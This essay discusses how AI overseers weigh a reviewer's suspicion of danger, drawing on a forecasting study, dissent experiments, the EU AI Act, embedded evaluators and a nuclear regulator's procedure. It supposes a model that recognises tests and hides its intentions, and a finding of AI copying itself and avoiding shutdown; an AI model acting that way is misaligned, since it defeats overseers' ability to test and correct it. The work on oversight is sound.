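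If a safety test raises an alarm, the alarm is equally strong evidence whatever motive someone had for requesting the test. But a person with a motive might choose a slow test or interpret the results unfairly, so someone else should run the test, and the people checking the code shouldn't know which model produced it.

An overseer can learn something about a reviewer's motives by offering a faster test that would be equally informative, or by proposing that a few customers use the model during testing. A reviewer who mainly wants the answer should usually accept the faster test. Refusing the limited release reveals less, because a sincere reviewer may think that even a small release could do irreversible harm.

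### Dangers that present tests cannot find

This objection is harder to answer. A model that recognised every test and concealed its intentions perfectly would defeat all five requirements and might be the most dangerous of all. A rule that rewards testable suspicions could lead overseers to focus on lesser dangers because they are easier to find.

The requirements rule out testing for a danger that no test can detect, but the committee must still consider that danger in its decision. It has to base the decision on the existing probability, and if that is above 2%, it should hold the model back or restrict it without waiting for a test. It should not treat clean results from tests that could never have found the danger as evidence against it.

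CSET recommends asking analysts to rate the strength of the evidence that a risk will occur separately from the evidence that it won't. For a danger that leaves no trace, both may be weak, and a single estimate of 1% would hide that.

The committee can also fund research into a better test. Suppose a new method would take 30 units to develop and would then let the company run a test like the reviewer's on 20 future models, with a net value of 3.89 units per model. The total benefit would be about 78 units, so the research would be worthwhile even though no single release could justify it. The person who raised the untestable danger might be the right one to help develop the method.

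### What each side said would change its mind

Predictions on which two sides disagree are surprisingly hard to find. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes an attempt by the Forecasting Research Institute to find some in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting competitions.

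In this form of research, called adversarial collaboration, opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence should change their minds. For eight weeks, the participants argued online and in moderated video calls. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's estimates. The participants made quick forecasts on 33 of the best and longer ones on four.

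The sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even this small convergence was partly due to outside events, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because of the public and political response to AI. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle to agreement.

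The participants then said how particular events by 2030 would change their estimates:

| Event by 2030 | Concerned group's median if it happens | Sceptics' median if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 6% | 0.1% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 2% | 0.1% |
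| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 28% | 1% |

METR's possible finding did most to bring the two sides together. Sceptics who distrusted long theoretical arguments said they would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold after a real demonstration. But their median forecast for such a demonstration was only 1%, compared with 25% in the concerned group. If nobody found such abilities, the concerned group would have lowered its estimate of the risk slightly, to about 23%. Some of its members would even have found a demonstration encouraging, because it would show that evaluators had caught the danger in time.

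For a typical pair, one from each group, the answer would be expected to close only about one percentage point of a gap of nearly 23. A positive result would have widened that pair's disagreement to about 30 points, because the concerned member would have become much more worried and the sceptic hardly at all. Whether the American government would require tests before deployment made no difference to the median member of either group.

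The evaluation could still have been worth doing, because a small chance of a large change in someone's estimate can be valuable. A person who starts at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of ending up above 1%, because today's estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold tomorrow. But suppose a catastrophe would lose a million units and restrictions on AI would lose 5,000, so restrictions make sense above 0.5%. A sceptic who sees a 1% chance that an evaluation will raise their estimate to 1% should value it at 50 units, even though they see a 99% chance that it will find nothing.

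One sceptic saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die. People whose estimates differ this much can still agree on a precaution, so a reviewer may do better to seek agreement on running the test than on the size of the risk.

In the study, the two groups had no top cruxes in common except changes of mind among people they already trusted, so a test that answered one group's doubts would often not persuade the other. The reviewer should therefore ask the nine experts, before the three weeks begin, which result would change their advice. If no result would, the committee needs to know before it pays for the testing.

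### Forecasts since 2023

The 2023 figures are out of date, since the participants met just after GPT-4 came out. There were only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, and the study's funder recommended most of the concerned group.

In the same institute's earlier tournament, in 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters underestimated it more. Yet across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. An overseer therefore can't settle the argument by siding with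 whoever has the better short-term record.

Larger surveys have followed. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) shows that both groups raised their expectations of AI's effect on society between 2025 and spring 2026, with superforecasters moving about twice as far. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), the median expert as of June 2026 gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. These were different people from those in 2023, answering a question about much smaller harms, so their similar estimates don't show that the two sides of 2023 have resolved their disagreement.

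Later studies have also built on the method. METR (2025) and the institute ran a pilot in which eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted the consequences of hypothetical results on AI's ability to do AI research. This is closer to what an overseer needs, because the participants judged what a result would mean before anyone had it. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used AI in a dispute between psychologists who aimed to design a decisive test together.

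### Sincere dissenters and appointed ones

A committee with no doubters might appoint someone to argue against the majority. After the 1973 war, Israeli military intelligence set up a department to do this. Experiments suggest that an appointed devil's advocate is a poor substitute for someone who actually disagrees.

*How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues had participants discuss how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant saw scripted arguments that appeared to come from three others. Two always agreed with the participant that the award should be low. The third either agreed too, argued sincerely for a high award, or argued for a high award because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical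 words, so any difference in their effect came from what the participant believed about the speaker.

Participants who faced the devil's advocate tended to think of more support for their existing view. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then measured the quantity and quality of the solutions people produced. Sincere dissent did better than three versions of the devil's advocate, including one who really held the assigned view.

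*Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) is closer to the committee's problem because it measured what information groups looked for. In the experiment, 201 employees and managers worked in groups of three. Groups tended to choose information that supported their preferred option. A member who really preferred another option reduced this bias more than an appointed devil's advocate did.

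The experiments measured how people thought and searched, mostly on problems far simpler than the safety of an AI model, so they don't show that sincere dissenters are usually right. Other experiments in the 1980s found that groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, so appointing one may still be better than having no dissent. But a company that already employs a worried reviewer would waste an advantage if it ignored that reviewer and appointed someone else to play devil's advocate.

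### Who can turn a suspicion into a test

Under Article 90 of the EU's AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts may alert the AI Office when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the Union. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. The standard for the reviewer is close to this one, since a suspicion is enough if it is specific. The Commission may then investigate, including by evaluating the model under Article 92, and must state its purpose and reasons when it requests access to the model.

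The alert comes from the panel, so a lone member first has to persuade colleagues, and the Commission may still decline to act on it. An engineer inside a company has no right to trigger an alert but is free to give the panel information.

American officials can restrict a model quickly, as they did on June 12, 2026, when the government used an export-control directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. But they still depend largely on companies' promises for tests, so the power to restrict access doesn't help a doubter find out whether a restriction is necessary.

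Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an internal body that could act for a minority. Its trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company, and it may request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. It had not requested one for the August 2026 report when Anthropic published it, and Mowshowitz thinks it should at least do so next time. Such a review would cover the company's argument and might lead to a recommendation for a test, but it would not be a test itself. It can still be useful, since METR publicly judged that an earlier report did not adequately support its conclusion, even though METR agreed that the risk was very low.

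Evaluators working inside the companies are better placed, because they may be able to check a suspicion themselves. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial of such access, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models. In October Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

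Anthropic compares the six to bank examiners who work inside a bank. The comparison makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because bank examiners have a regulator's legal powers and METR is there by agreement. OpenAI's four embedded organisations are limited to agreed scopes, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

### The nuclear regulator's procedure

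The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long had a formal procedure for employees who disagree with its technical decisions. An employee files a "differing professional opinion", in which they set out the prevailing view, explain their disagreement and assess what could happen if the agency doesn't change course. A panel, usually of three people, reviews it, and one member comes from a list the employee supplies. A senior manager then decides, and the employee can appeal.

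Michael Peck, formerly the agency's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the procedure in 2013. He argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that important equipment could withstand the shaking that newly studied faults might cause. The panel disagreed, and the agency rejected his appeal in September 2014, more than a year after he filed.

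The procedure guarantees an answer from people who have studied the objection, which Rodney Rocha never got at NASA. It doesn't guarantee a test, and a year would be far too long for a three-week decision. Peck's argument also implied a shutdown, which is more than a check. AI companies could borrow the written opinion and the panel member chosen by the dissenter, but they would need a deadline measured in days. They could also let the panel order a small test without approval from the managers responsible for the release.

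### Publishing the evidence

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the greatest need is for much more concrete evidence. Some of it should come from outside investigators who form hypotheses and look for ways to test them. Most proposals for outside oversight would have evaluators verify what companies say about safety. Cotra argues that this should come later, because companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute, and no company makes public claims that cover all the important questions.

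A minority may suspect a danger that the company never made a claim about. Anthropic's August report lists eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe and argues that each is unlikely. Mowshowitz objects that dealing with eight dangers one has thought of provides little evidence about the ones nobody listed. Checking the company's eight arguments would not answer that objection, but an open-ended investigation might.

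Cotra wants investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Rival companies would then learn enough from one another to copy methods that work, which is hard to do through private exchanges for legal and social reasons. Outside scientists, who have less to gain from fast development, could join the debate about safety standards. Readers could also judge whether the evaluators had done well, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly evaluators.

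There are strong reasons to publish evidence, but some of it is more useful if kept secret. Publishing a detailed attack could help criminals, and developers can train a model to pass a published test. Cotra accepts that investigators will have to leave out companies' trade secrets and that METR did not publish everything behind its own report on the Hugging Face incident. Companies' promises also need to be verified, even precise ones such as a promise to stop training at a certain threshold.

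Even partial publication would make the reviewer's task easier. If another company had published results from long jobs, including how it trained its model and how often weaknesses appeared, the reviewer could compare that training with this model's before asking for anything. Good results from a similarly trained model would weaken the case for the three weeks, while bad results would give the nine experts some evidence from outside their own company.
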